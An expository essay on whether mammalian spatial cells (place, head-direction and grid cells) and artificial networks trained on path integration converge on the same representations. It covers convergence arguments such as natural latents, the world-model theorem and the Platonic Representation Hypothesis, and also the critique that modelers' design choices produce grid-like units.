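# Do Brains and Artificial Agents Converge on the Same Spatial Codes?

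## Spatial cells in mammals and what it means for a network to match them

Mammals have neurons in and around the hippocampus whose firing depends on where the animal is or which way it faces. The best known are place cells, which fire in one or a few regions of an environment, and grid cells, which fire at many positions that together form a triangular lattice. Some artificial neural networks trained on spatial tasks contain units whose activity looks much the same when plotted the same way. This raises the question of whether capable learners, biological or artificial, arrive at the same internal codes for the world, or whether the people who built the networks put the resemblance there. Any answer depends on what "the same code" means, which is not obvious.

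### Place cells, head-direction cells and grid cells

Rats with a damaged hippocampus do badly in mazes. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, suspected that such rats had lost an internal map, and looked for one by recording from hippocampal neurons while healthy rats moved about freely. They put microelectrodes into 23 animals, according to *The Psychologist* magazine. They found place cells, which are silent most of the time and fire when the animal's head enters a particular region, called the cell's place field. The review *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location* explains that fields differ in size and location from cell to cell, so the animal's position can be determined from which cells are active at a given moment. In a familiar room, a field usually stays put for days, even with the lights off. In a different room, the same cells take up new fields that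 are arranged differently relative to one another, which neuroscientists call remapping.

Head-direction cells fire according to the animal's heading, regardless of its position. In *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats*, Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990) let rats roam a cylinder whose main landmark was a white card on the wall, and tracked position and heading using two coloured lights on the animal's head. About a quarter of the cells they recorded fired according to heading. Blair and Sharp note that because each such cell has its own preferred direction, the population gives a continuous signal of where the head points. A cell's firing rate falls on either side of its preferred direction, and the whole peak is roughly 60° to 150° wide.

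That description of a peak and its width is a description of a tuning curve: a unit's average activity as a function of some variable. When the variable is position in a room, the curve becomes a surface, or rate map. The *Supplementary Methods* (2005) to the paper that announced grid cells give a recipe for one. A camera system samples the rat's position 50 times a second. The firing rate at a point $x$ is then

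$$\lambda(x)=\frac{\sum_{i} K\!\left(\frac{s_i-x}{h}\right)}{\int_0^T K\!\left(\frac{y(t)-x}{h}\right)dt}$$

where $s_i$ is the rat's location at the $i$-th spike, $y(t)$ its location at time $t$, and $K$ a bell-shaped weighting function of width $h$ = 3 cm. The top counts spikes near $x$ and the bottom counts seconds near $x$. If the rat spends 4 seconds around a spot and the cell fires 20 times there, the rate is about 5 spikes a second. Dividing by time matters, because otherwise a corner where the rat likes to sit would look like a firing field.

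*Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues, 2005) describes the firing patterns of neurons one synapse upstream of the hippocampus. Earlier recordings in small boxes had already shown neurons there with several firing fields each. In a round enclosure 2 m across, the fields sat at the corners of equilateral triangles covering the whole floor. The team checked this by sliding each cell's rate map over itself and computing the correlation at every offset. They found a central peak with six others around it, 60° apart, as expected for a triangular lattice. Across the 45 cells tested in this enclosure, spacing ranged from 39 to 73 cm, but within a single cell's grid the distances from the central peak to the other six varied by only about 3 cm.

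Landmarks anchor the lattice. When the experimenters turned a cue card on the wall by 90°, the grids of all 24 recorded cells turned with it. But the lattice doesn't depend on seeing the landmarks. In total darkness, 33 cells kept their grids at the same spacing, though the fields were somewhat blurred or displaced. In a bigger enclosure, a cell had more fields at the same density, as if the pattern could go on indefinitely.

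Neighbouring grid cells have the same spacing and orientation but differ in where their fields fall. For some years it was unclear whether spacing changes smoothly across the entorhinal cortex or in jumps. Stensola, Stensola and colleagues (2012), in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized*, recorded 968 grid cells in 15 rats, up to 186 of them in one animal, and found that spacing changes in jumps. The cells cluster into grid modules, groups with a common spacing and orientation whose firing patterns are shifted copies of one another. Each module's average spacing is about 1.42 times that of the next smaller one. The team detected at most four or five modules in any rat and guessed, from how much tissue they had sampled, that the full number is below ten. Grid cells don't remap the way place cells do. They fire in every environment, and *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells*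 describes their relations to one another as rigid.

### Path integration, and networks that learn it

The lattice persists in darkness, which suggests that the animal's own movements drive it. Tracking position by adding up those movements is called path integration. For example, a rat that runs 3 m east and then 4 m north from its nest could add the two runs to work out that the nest is 5 m away in a straight line, 3 m west and 4 m south. This requires no landmarks, but without them errors go uncorrected. If the rat's sense of heading is off by 5°, its position estimate will be off by about 87 cm after a 10 m run, which is more than the widest spacing in that first sample of grids. Hafting and colleagues proposed that landmark memories in the hippocampus occasionally correct the estimate.

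There is fairly good evidence that grid cells take part in path integration. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of theories of why grid cells exist, cites an experiment in which removing one type of receptor from the region disrupted grid cells, left other spatial cells intact, and made the animals worse at path integration. But grid cells may not perform path integration alone. Another review, *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, gives reason to think that more of the brain is involved.

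The artificial counterpart is a recurrent network, a neural network whose activity at one step feeds into the next, so that it can hold a memory. In its standard form

$$r_{t+1}=\sigma(W r_t+U a_t+b)$$

where $r_t$ lists the activity of all the units at step $t$, $a_t$ is the latest movement, the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ hold the adjustable numbers, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Researchers simulate many random walks, feed the network the speed and direction at each step, and compare its output with a readout target, for example the true coordinates. A training algorithm then adjusts $W$, $U$ and $b$ to shrink the error.

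Afterwards, the researchers analyze the units as they would neurons. As the simulated animal wanders around its arena, they average each unit's activity at each location. This produces a rate map for each unit, and every test used to detect lattices in rat neurons can be applied to it unchanged.

Path integration seems to require little of a network. A single linear unit with a weight of 1 onto itself adds its inputs perfectly. Given inputs of 3, 4 and −2, its activity is 3, then 7, then 5. Two such units, one for each coordinate, form a complete path integrator, and their rate maps are smooth ramps with no lattice. A network with noise and saturating units needs a somewhat more complex mechanism, but a lattice is still far from the first solution one would expect.

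Yet since 2018 several groups have reported lattices. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, found grid-like units in small networks trained to output coordinates. Banino and colleagues, in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, found them in a network that they then built into a navigating agent. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) later traced hexagonal patterns to a particular way of scaling the velocity input. These results were striking because the movement inputs had no periodic structure. Cueva and Wei suggested that grid cells and their neighbours may be "a natural solution for representing space efficiently" in circuits with recurrent connections. A rat's brain and a network trained by an error-reducing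 algorithm share almost no history, so if both end up with the same odd code, the most likely common cause is the problem they both solve. And if one problem can determine the code that solves it, perhaps others can too, and any good enough learner will find those codes. This inference holds only if the resemblance is real and the networks' builders did not supply it.

### Four levels of match

How real the resemblance is depends on what one compares. For example, two systems might encode position on a track with 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11. The first has a place code of 12 units, one for each position. The second has a grid code of seven units in two modules. In module A, three units take turns, so that A0 is active at 0, 3, 6 and 9, A1 at 1, 4, 7 and 10, and A2 at 2, 5, 8 and 11. In module B, four units take turns in the same way.

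| Position | Place code | Grid code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P0 | A0, B0 |
| 1 | P1 | A1, B1 |
| 4 | P4 | A1, B0 |
| 7 | P7 | A1, B3 |
| 8 | P8 | A2, B0 |
| 9 | P9 | A0, B1 |

No two positions have the same pair of grid units, so the grid code, like the place code, identifies each position exactly. It also uses fewer units. With a third module of five units, it would have 12 units, as many as the place code, and would distinguish 60 positions instead of 12.

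The first level at which two systems can match is content, meaning what can be read out of their activity. The place code and the grid code match at this level, because looking up the active units in the table gives the position without error from either. But this match depends on a decoder that can use combinations of units. A weighted sum of unit activities easily recovers position from the place code (with unit P7 given the weight 7, and so on) but can't recover it from the grid code. Positions 0 and 1 between them switch on A0, B0, A1 and B1, and so do positions 4 and 9. Any weighted sum must therefore give the two pairs the same total, but the positions add up to 1 in the first pair and 13 in the second. Dorrell and Whittington make the general point that codes built from combinations need a nonlinear readout. A claim that position "can be decoded" from a network therefore means little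 unless we know which decoder was used.

Geometry is about which situations a system encodes as similar. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, define it by the distances between activity patterns, for every pair of situations:

$$d(x,x')=\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert$$

with $f(x)$ the list of all the units' average activities at $x$. In the place code, any two positions differ in exactly two units, so every distance is √2. In the grid code, positions 0 and 1 differ in four units and lie 2 apart, while 0 and 3 have A0 in common and lie only √2 apart. This system encodes position 0 as more like position 3 than like its own neighbour. Units that switch fully on or off exaggerate the effect, since real firing fields overlap and make neighbouring positions similar. The repetition is real, however, and Hafting and colleagues worried about it in rats: the activity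 at different corners of one lattice may be hard to tell apart, unless the brain combines grids of different spacing.

The third level, unit tuning, is what single units respond to. P7 has one field on the track and A1 has four, so their rate maps are easy to tell apart. Most people who say that a network "has grid cells" are referring to its units' rate maps.

Tuning and geometry are easy to confuse because the tuning curves of a whole population determine all the distances between its activity patterns. But the same distances can come from different tuning curves. The 12 activity patterns of the place code can be treated as 12 points in a 12-dimensional space. If they are all rotated together, every distance stays at √2, and a weighted sum still recovers the position. But each unit is now a mixture of the old ones, typically with some activity all along the track, and there may be no place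 cells left. (Some of the mixtures also take negative values, which an artificial unit may be able to do but a firing rate can't.) Someone comparing distances would therefore judge the rotated system identical to the original, while someone comparing individual units would judge it entirely different. A handful of lattice-like units among hundreds of others also determines neither the tuning nor the geometry of the whole population.

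The last level is mechanism, or how the code changes when the animal moves. When the animal takes one step to the right on the track, activity in the place code passes to the next unit. In the grid code, each module advances by one, so A1 and B3 at position 7 give way to A2 and B0 at position 8. This rule is the same everywhere on the track because the units of a module are shifted copies of one another. Dorrell and Whittington explain that if each unit had several fields scattered at random, the system would need to learn a separate transition for every combination of active units.

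A third system keeps a running total in one extra unit and uses it to determine which of the seven grid units to switch on at each moment. Its A and B units have exactly the tuning of the grid code, but the system would still track its position if they were all deleted. Recording those seven units during ordinary movement would not reveal this difference, so an experimenter would have to interfere with them. Such cases may not be far-fetched, since Dorrell and Whittington think that brains and standard trained networks update their estimates of position by fundamentally different mechanisms.

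So whether the place code and the grid code are "the same representation" has no answer until someone names the level. They have the same content, for a reader who can use combinations, and differ in geometry and in unit tuning. The dispute over brains and networks has the same trouble on a larger scale, because its parties often argue from evidence at different levels. There are broadly three positions:

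- Convergence: capable learners facing the same world tend to arrive at the same representations, and grid-like units in trained networks are an instance of it.
- Modelers' choices: the networks resemble the brain because researchers chose targets, architectures and settings that produce lattices.
- Shared constraints: brains and networks develop similar codes when they face the same specific requirements, such as path integration with activity that can't go below zero, and have no reason to when the requirements differ.

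## The case that capable learners converge on shared representations

Supporters of convergence argue that if the world has structure that is useful for many tasks, any learner that is good at enough of those tasks should learn that structure, whether it is a brain or an artificial agent. Similar convergence should then appear in vision and language. Both theorems and experiments support this view, but they don't all support the same kind of match. The theorems concern the content of representations. So far, mostly experiments have addressed whether two systems also agree in geometry, tuning or mechanism.

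### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2024) make the simplest of the arguments, which they call the contravariance principle. As Huh, Cheung and colleagues summarize it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), an easy goal has many solutions and a challenging goal has comparatively few. Two learners that have each solved a hard problem are therefore more likely to have found similar solutions. Huh and colleagues extend this to learners with many tasks. Each additional task rules out some representations that were good enough for the others, so generalists have fewer to choose from than specialists.

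The 12-position track shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a system assigns one of 12 internal states to each position and can use the same state for several positions. There are 12¹², or about 8.9 trillion, possible assignments. About 468 billion of them let the system report which half of the track the animal is in, but only about 479 million, roughly a thousandth as many, let it report the exact position.

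But the remaining codes are all relabelings of one another. They have the same content, so the task gives no reason to prefer any of them. This includes the place code and the grid code, since both identify every position. Something other than task success must determine which code a learner uses, such as noise, energy use or how easily a training algorithm can find each code. The other two views in the dispute are largely about which factor that is.

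### Natural latents

A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different learners would arrive at because the world's structure favours it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalised this idea mathematically in *Natural Latents*. They take the evidence of convergence largely as given, citing Huh and colleagues among others, and ask what could guarantee it.

In their setup, two agents called Alice and Bob observe the same two things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and assign the same probabilities to them. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that the agent infers without observing it directly. Bob's may be quite unlike Alice's. When can Alice be sure that someone could compute her variable $\Lambda$ from Bob's, whatever Bob has chosen? Wentworth and Lorell give two conditions. The first is mediation:

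$$P[X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda]=P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\,P[X_2\mid\Lambda]$$

In words, once we know $\Lambda$, neither observation tells us anything more about the other. The second is redundancy:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

so that either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. A variable that satisfies both is a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which we could measure from any sizeable chunk of it, and which accounts for everything that distant chunks have in common.

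Position can play the same role for an animal with several senses. Suppose a rat is equally likely to be at any of the 12 positions on the track. Its view, $X_1$, shows its position and whether a faulty lamp is lit. Each position has its own smell, so what the rat smells, $X_2$, also identifies its position, along with whether there is a draught. The lamp and the draught are independent of each other and of the position. Position then meets both conditions. Either sense reveals it, and once we know it, the view adds only whether the lamp is lit, which doesn't help predict the draught.

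Bob might use a variable that combines the position with the state of the lamp. This also mediates, and ignoring the lamp gives Alice's variable. He couldn't use only the half of the track that the rat is in, because within each half the view would still help to predict the smell. By the theorem, every variable that mediates determines the position. This is because, given Bob's variable, the smell adds no information about the view. The view determines the position, so the smell adds no information about the position either. But the smell alone determines the position, so Bob's variable must already determine it.

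Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the raw view or the raw smell as his latent variable, since each trivially mediates. For Alice's variable to be computable from anything Bob might pick, it must be computable from the view alone and from the smell alone, which is the redundancy condition.

A similar result holds when the nose makes errors. Suppose the track is circular and the nose mistakes the position for one of the two adjacent ones 10% of the time. The smell then reduces the uncertainty about the position from 3.6 bits to about 0.57 bits, and by the same reasoning, Bob's variable leaves at most that much uncertainty.

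However, how finely the two agents must agree depends on the senses. If the nose can only distinguish the two halves of the track, the natural latent is which half the rat is in, and Bob isn't guaranteed to represent anything finer. It also depends on which observations one compares. Between two glimpses an hour apart, the rat's position has changed but the room hasn't, so the natural latent is more likely to be the room. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent.

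A more basic worry is that real learners may not resemble Bob. The theorem requires the agents to make identical predictions and each agent's variable to account for everything the two observations share. A network that has learned one task may meet neither requirement. Wentworth and Lorell have a partial answer. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything the observations share, so a predictor with limited bandwidth should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable recoverable from each observation separately, so a system that has to cope with losing an input should tend to track it. They present both claims as intuitive and haven't proved them.

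Even if every learner were like Bob, their representations would share the same content but not necessarily the same format. A place code, a grid code and a rotated mixture of place cells would all serve as his variable, because position can be computed from each. Nothing in the conditions favours the triangular lattice of a grid code.

### World models in capable agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start from what an agent can do, whereas mediation and redundancy are conditions on its internal variables. They describe an agent by its policy, which takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action, and they assume nothing about how the agent chooses that action. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. It offers at least two actions, its transition probabilities stay constant over time, and the agent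 observes its state fully. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as "first reach this state, then that one", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, on every such goal, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

The theorem is that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

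$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, goals with two subgoals give an error bound of about 0.75, which is too loose to be useful. With 101 subgoals the bound falls to about 0.07. Rare transitions are still hard to estimate, because if $P$ is 0.01, the same 101 subgoals give a bound of about 0.015. This is larger than $P$ itself, so the agent's behaviour is compatible with a model in which the transition never happens.

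The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. For example, a step to the right on a slippery track might succeed 90% of the time. An experimenter could ask the agent either to succeed more than $r$ times in 100 attempts or to succeed at most $r$ times, and have it commit to one alternative with its first action. A competent agent commits to the first when $r$ is well below 90 and to the second when $r$ is well above 90. The experimenter can infer the 90% success rate from the value of $r$ at which the agent switches. Repeating this for every state and action yields a complete world model, meaning one that predicts how the environment responds to actions.

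Long horizons are essential here. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with only immediate goals can have an optimal policy that reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. But the assumption of uniform competence may be stronger than necessary. The agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions failed completely at some goals, which makes the formal bound useless, yet the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents mastered longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses uneven competence in theory. It gives a separate guarantee for each transition, based on the agent's performance on goals whose best achievable success depends on that transition alone.

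Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't be trained to generalize to long-horizon tasks without learning a world model. This is a strong result about what the agent learns, but the model is implicit in the policy, and a gigantic table listing the best action for every history and goal would also contain it. They say explicitly that they haven't shown that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else.

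The assumption of full observation is the more serious limit for the comparison with rats. An agent that fully observes the state always knows where it is, so it doesn't need path integration. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables if it couldn't observe everything. They recover how positions lead to one another, but the theorem doesn't determine how the agent encodes the positions themselves.

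### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues make a bolder claim about the geometry of representations. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that neural networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Under the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner would recover that world from either.

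Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this convergence. The first is the argument from many tasks. The second is capacity. If there is a best representation, two small networks may be unable to express it and may end up with different approximations, whereas two large ones can both get close. The third is simplicity. A very large network could solve its tasks in needlessly complicated and idiosyncratic ways, but training seems to favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this bias grows with network size. The simplicity argument matters most for the dispute because it is an attempt to explain why networks learn one solution rather than another when several would solve the tasks.

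For an idealized world, they can also say what the shared geometry would be. They consider contrastive learners, which learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and capacity, the dot product of two encodings $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ approaches

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together within a certain time window, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose a rat spends a tenth of its time in each of two places. By chance, an ordered pair of moments would combine them 1% of the time. If the pair turns up within the window 4% of the time instead, the first term is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. For a learner that only sees and one that only smells, the result is the same number, provided that each place has a unique look and a unique smell. So they agree on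 all the dot products, and therefore on all the distances.

This argument doesn't predict what individual units respond to, because rotating all the encodings together leaves every dot product unchanged. The geometry depends on the learner's design as well as on the world, because the designer chooses the time window, and a longer window changes $P(a,b)$ and therefore the distances.

Huh and colleagues test the hypothesis on real networks by comparing nearest neighbours. They find the ten images that a vision model encodes as most similar to a given image. They also take the image's caption and find the ten captions that a language model encodes as most similar to it. If three of those captions belong to images in the first list, the image scores 0.3. The alignment of the two models is the average score over all images. The same method works for two vision models that receive the same images.

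Among 78 vision models with various architectures and objectives, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than the weak ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also aligned better with vision models, even though neither kind was trained on the other's data. CLIP models, which learn from images and text together, aligned best with language models. They aligned less well after further training on image classification alone, as one would expect if training on general tasks drives convergence and training on narrow ones undoes it. More detailed captions also increased alignment.

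The trend toward convergence is clearer than how far the models have converged. Alignment between vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that score indicates strong or weak alignment.

### Whether the convergence survives correction

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common, for two reasons. First, when samples are limited, encodings with more dimensions are more likely to correlate by chance. Second, researchers commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, while two with 10 layers each allow only 100, so the best match between the deeper models tends to be higher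 by chance.

They correct the score by repeatedly shuffling the captions, so that each one goes with the wrong image, and recomputing the score each time. If the original score was the best match among all layers, they also take the best match in each shuffled run. The score that only 5% of shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero. If that threshold is 0.4, for instance, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

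Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images, and measured how closely the similarity scores followed the language models' ability. For linear CKA, a popular measure that uses all pairs of samples, the correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The nearest-neighbour measure kept a correlation of about 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive to the distances between close neighbours showed no alignment. So as the language models become more capable, their representations increasingly match those of the vision models in which items are near each other, but not in how near they are. Gröger and colleagues see this as a refinement of the hypothesis, since a match in all distances would imply a match in neighbours, but not the other way round.

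Their analysis also helps interpret the score of 0.16. With ten neighbours among 1,024 samples, one pair of layers would be expected to score 10/1023, or about 0.01, by chance. Even allowing for the search over layers, 0.16 is probably well above chance, but it means the models share fewer than two neighbours in ten on average.

The surviving version of the hypothesis still requires more similarity than place cells and grid cells have. In a place code with slightly overlapping fields, the nearest neighbours of position 5 on the track are 4 and 6. In the toy grid code, they are 1, 2, 8, 9 and 11, which each share one active unit with 5, while 4 and 6 share none. The two codes have no nearest neighbours in common, so they would score zero even though both encode position. Real grid cells have broader fields and would score higher. But a rat's place cells and grid cells are one synapse apart,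 so one brain already holds two different geometries for the same variable. Anyone who claims that networks converge on the brain's geometry of space has to specify which part of the brain they mean.

### What similar geometry can establish

Philosophers have a more basic objection to the hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that encodings from different kinds of data align, but finds the Platonic explanation unclear. In Huh and colleagues' formal account, the endpoint involves the probability distribution over events in the world. That distribution isn't itself a representation, so representations couldn't converge on it. One could reply that the account also includes something more specific, the table of dot products that every ideal contrastive learner would share, but this covers only such learners in a world where each observation identifies the event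 behind it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations lose information.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures based on covariance can't determine what a representation is about, because a state that reliably occurs with one thing usually occurs with others too. This is known as the disjunction problem. On a track where the coffee smell is always at position 7, seven steps from the door, one system could track the smell while another counted steps. Their similarity structures might match perfectly until somebody moved the coffee. Hafting and colleagues ran comparable tests on grid cells by moving a cue card and darkening the enclosure, and found that the cells follow neither the card alone nor the visible room. Similarity scores computed from a fixed set of images and captions include no such intervention.

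Huh and colleagues cite work, starting with Yamins and colleagues in 2014, in which networks trained on visual tasks align substantially with the visual system, and they suggest that the two face similar tasks and data. This is the best-developed case outside spatial coding, and the networks were not trained to imitate neurons. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from the hypothesis that, if scale and the other proposed drivers push models towards a representation that brains share, each driver should also increase the alignment between models and brains. However, researchers often measure this alignment by fitting a model's many units to brain recordings, and Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that high-dimensional fits can inflate the scores, so a network can predict neurons well without being very brain-like.

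Huh and colleagues also raise a social explanation for some of the convergence. Researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform like humans, and they favour designs that suit the available hardware. If everyone copies the same few successful designs, their models will be more alike than they need to be to represent the world accurately.

### Universality in circuits

None of these arguments predicts that a network will contain a unit that looks like a grid cell. The idea that comes closest is what researchers who study the inner workings of networks call *universality*. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They define a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity, often a single unit, and a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Their claim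 therefore covers unit tuning and mechanism as well.

Olah and colleagues' clearest example is the curve detector, a unit in a vision network that responds to a curved edge at a particular orientation. Curve detectors come in families tuned to different orientations. When an image is rotated, activity passes from one member to the next, much as head-direction cells take over from each other when a rat turns. Olah and colleagues worked out from the weights how these units detect curves, and when they set the weights by hand to follow the same procedure, the new units behaved much like the originals. They found curve detectors in four well-known vision networks of different design. In these networks they also found units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which seem to help locate the edges of objects against a blurred background.

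Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. They note that units in two networks may correlate strongly and still detect different features, such as fur and dogs' bodies. The evidence would be much stronger, they say, if researchers found a feature in artificial networks first and then discovered it in brains. Finding curve detectors in networks was no great surprise, because biologists already believed that brains have them. Grid cells were found in brains first, and the people who trained the networks knew what to look for.

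In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested universality on a task for which they could work out the network's entire method, combining two elements of a mathematical group. One of the simplest groups is addition on a circle. On a circular track with 12 positions, for example, the task amounts to adding a displacement to the current position, which is a simple form of path integration. A move of 8 from position 7 leads to 15, which wraps around to position 3.

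In this case their algorithm turns the position $a$ and the displacement $b$ into rotations, combines the rotations, and compares the result with every candidate answer $c$. Each candidate's score is

$$2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of positions and $k$ is a frequency. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct answer. With $k=1$, each position corresponds to 30°, so positions 7 and 8 become 210° and 240°. Together they make 450°, which is the same as 90°, and 90° is position 3. With $k=5$, each position corresponds to 150°, and 7 and 8 become 330° and 120°. They again add up to 90°, which at this frequency is also position 3. Either frequency solves the problem. But a unit that follows the cosine of the first angle has one peak around the track, and a unit that follows the second has five.

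Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four random starting points for each. All the networks used a version of this algorithm. To check that it was responsible for the answers, they removed the component that carried most of the combined result from one network, and its performance fell from almost perfect to worse than guessing. The choice of frequencies, or of their equivalents in more complicated groups, varied with the random starting point. For the group of all reorderings of five objects, they trained 50 networks with the same design and data. Most learned two of the possible components and some learned more, but they didn't consistently learn the simpler components rather than the more complex ones.

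Chughtai and colleagues describe this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits. The networks share a mechanism but differ in how their units are tuned, the reverse of two systems that have identical rate maps but update them differently. If path-integrating networks behave similarly, many should develop periodic units, with periods that vary from run to run, but triangular lattices should appear only where some further requirement narrows the choice. This prediction extrapolates from small networks on tasks with exact algebraic rules, and the study didn't test larger models on practical tasks. Even in its simple setting, the results depended on the network's design. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, consistently learned fewer components than simpler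 networks did, despite having more parameters.

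## The case that modelers' choices produce the similarity

A network can perform path integration with many different codes, much as it can perform addition on a circle with many different frequencies, so something besides the task must favour a triangular lattice. Those who hold the modelers' choices position attribute the lattice to researchers' decisions about what the networks should output, which values their units could take and what training should penalize. Critics argue that lattices appear only under a few of those decisions, which nobody would have made without grid cells in mind.

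### What the builders chose

All the networks at issue have to path-integrate, but their readout targets differ. Cueva and Wei chose plain coordinates. Their units used the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1, and during training they added noise and penalized high activity. The lattices that formed took their shape from the arena. As Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) point out in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, they were square in square arenas and hexagonal in triangular ones. (Hexagonal is the usual word in this literature for the triangular pattern of real grid cells, which rats also show in square boxes.)

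Banino and colleagues trained their path-integrating network to predict a different target, the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. Each simulated place cell had one very sharp peak. The movements went into an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, and then into a layer of units with no connections among themselves. The researchers applied dropout to this layer, silencing a random half of its units at each training step, and reported hexagonal units there.

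How hexagonal the units were depends on how one measures it. The standard measure is the grid score, which comes from work on rats. Researchers make the same map of correlations that Hafting and colleagues used to detect lattices, rotate it in steps of 30°, and correlate each rotated copy with the original. A hexagonal lattice matches itself after 60° and 120° but not after 30°, 90° or 150°, so the score is the lowest correlation at the first two angles minus the highest at the other three. If these are 0.6 and −0.2, the unit scores 0.8.

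*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) compared the units of Banino and colleagues with maps made of smoothed random noise. The units didn't score higher than the noise. The network also failed outside the arena where it had learned. When the simulated animal walked past where a wall had been, the units' activity usually froze at the value it had at the wall.

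Sorscher and colleagues then built a simpler network of 4,096 recurrent units and trained it to reproduce the activity of 512 simulated place cells in a square arena 2.2 m wide. The simulated cells have a centre-surround profile, with positive activity near the middle of the field and negative activity in a ring around it. They also replaced tanh with the ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative input, and added a small penalty on the recurrent weights. Many units developed regular hexagonal lattices, and the network could path-integrate well beyond the walls of the training arena. Sorscher and colleagues trained networks with and without each feature, and found that the nonnegativity imposed by ReLU raised the grid scores, while the weight penalty improved performance outside the arena.

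| Network | Readout target | Units with the patterns | Regularization | Pattern in a square arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | Two coordinates | Recurrent, tanh | Noise, penalty on activity | Square |
| Banino and colleagues | Sharply peaked place cells, head-direction cells | Separate linear layer | 50% dropout | Irregular, sometimes hexagonal |
| Sorscher and colleagues | Centre-surround place cells | Recurrent, ReLU | Small penalty on weights | Hexagonal |

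Networks lower in the table have spatial codes more like those of rats, but their designs also depart further from the basic task. The network with the simplest training target produced square grids.

### From a centre-surround target to hexagons

Sorscher and colleagues explain mathematically why the last design works, and critics have since used much of the same mathematics to argue against them. The derivation covers only the output step, in which weighted sums of the units' activity must reproduce the target, and leaves out how the network keeps track of position. It starts with a single unit.

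Let $g$ be the unit's rate map, written as a list with one number for each small patch of the arena and scaled so that the squares of the numbers add up to 1. Let $P$ be a table of the target activity, with a row for each patch and a column for each simulated place cell. With the best possible output weights, the error is

$$\lVert P-gg^{\top}P\rVert^2$$

This is smallest when $g^{\top}\Sigma g$ is largest, where $\Sigma=PP^{\top}$. Each entry of $\Sigma$ measures how similar the target activity is at two positions. If training follows the gradient, the map changes according to

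$$\frac{dg}{dt}=\Sigma g-\lambda g$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the overall size of $g$ constant. So activity at one position encourages activity wherever the target is similar, and discourages activity wherever the target is opposite.

The simulated place cells all have the same shape and cover the arena evenly, so the similarity of two positions depends only on the displacement between them. Away from the walls, the patterns that grow under such a rule without changing shape are plane waves, which are parallel stripes of smoothly rising and falling activity. A wave's growth rate is its power in the target's tuning curve, $|\hat p(k)|^2$, where $k$ is the spatial frequency, $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength. The Fourier transform $\hat p$ gives how much of each wave the curve contains. Because growth is exponential, small differences in power matter. After 50 units of time, a wave that grows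 at a rate of 1 is about 150 times stronger than one that grows at 0.9.

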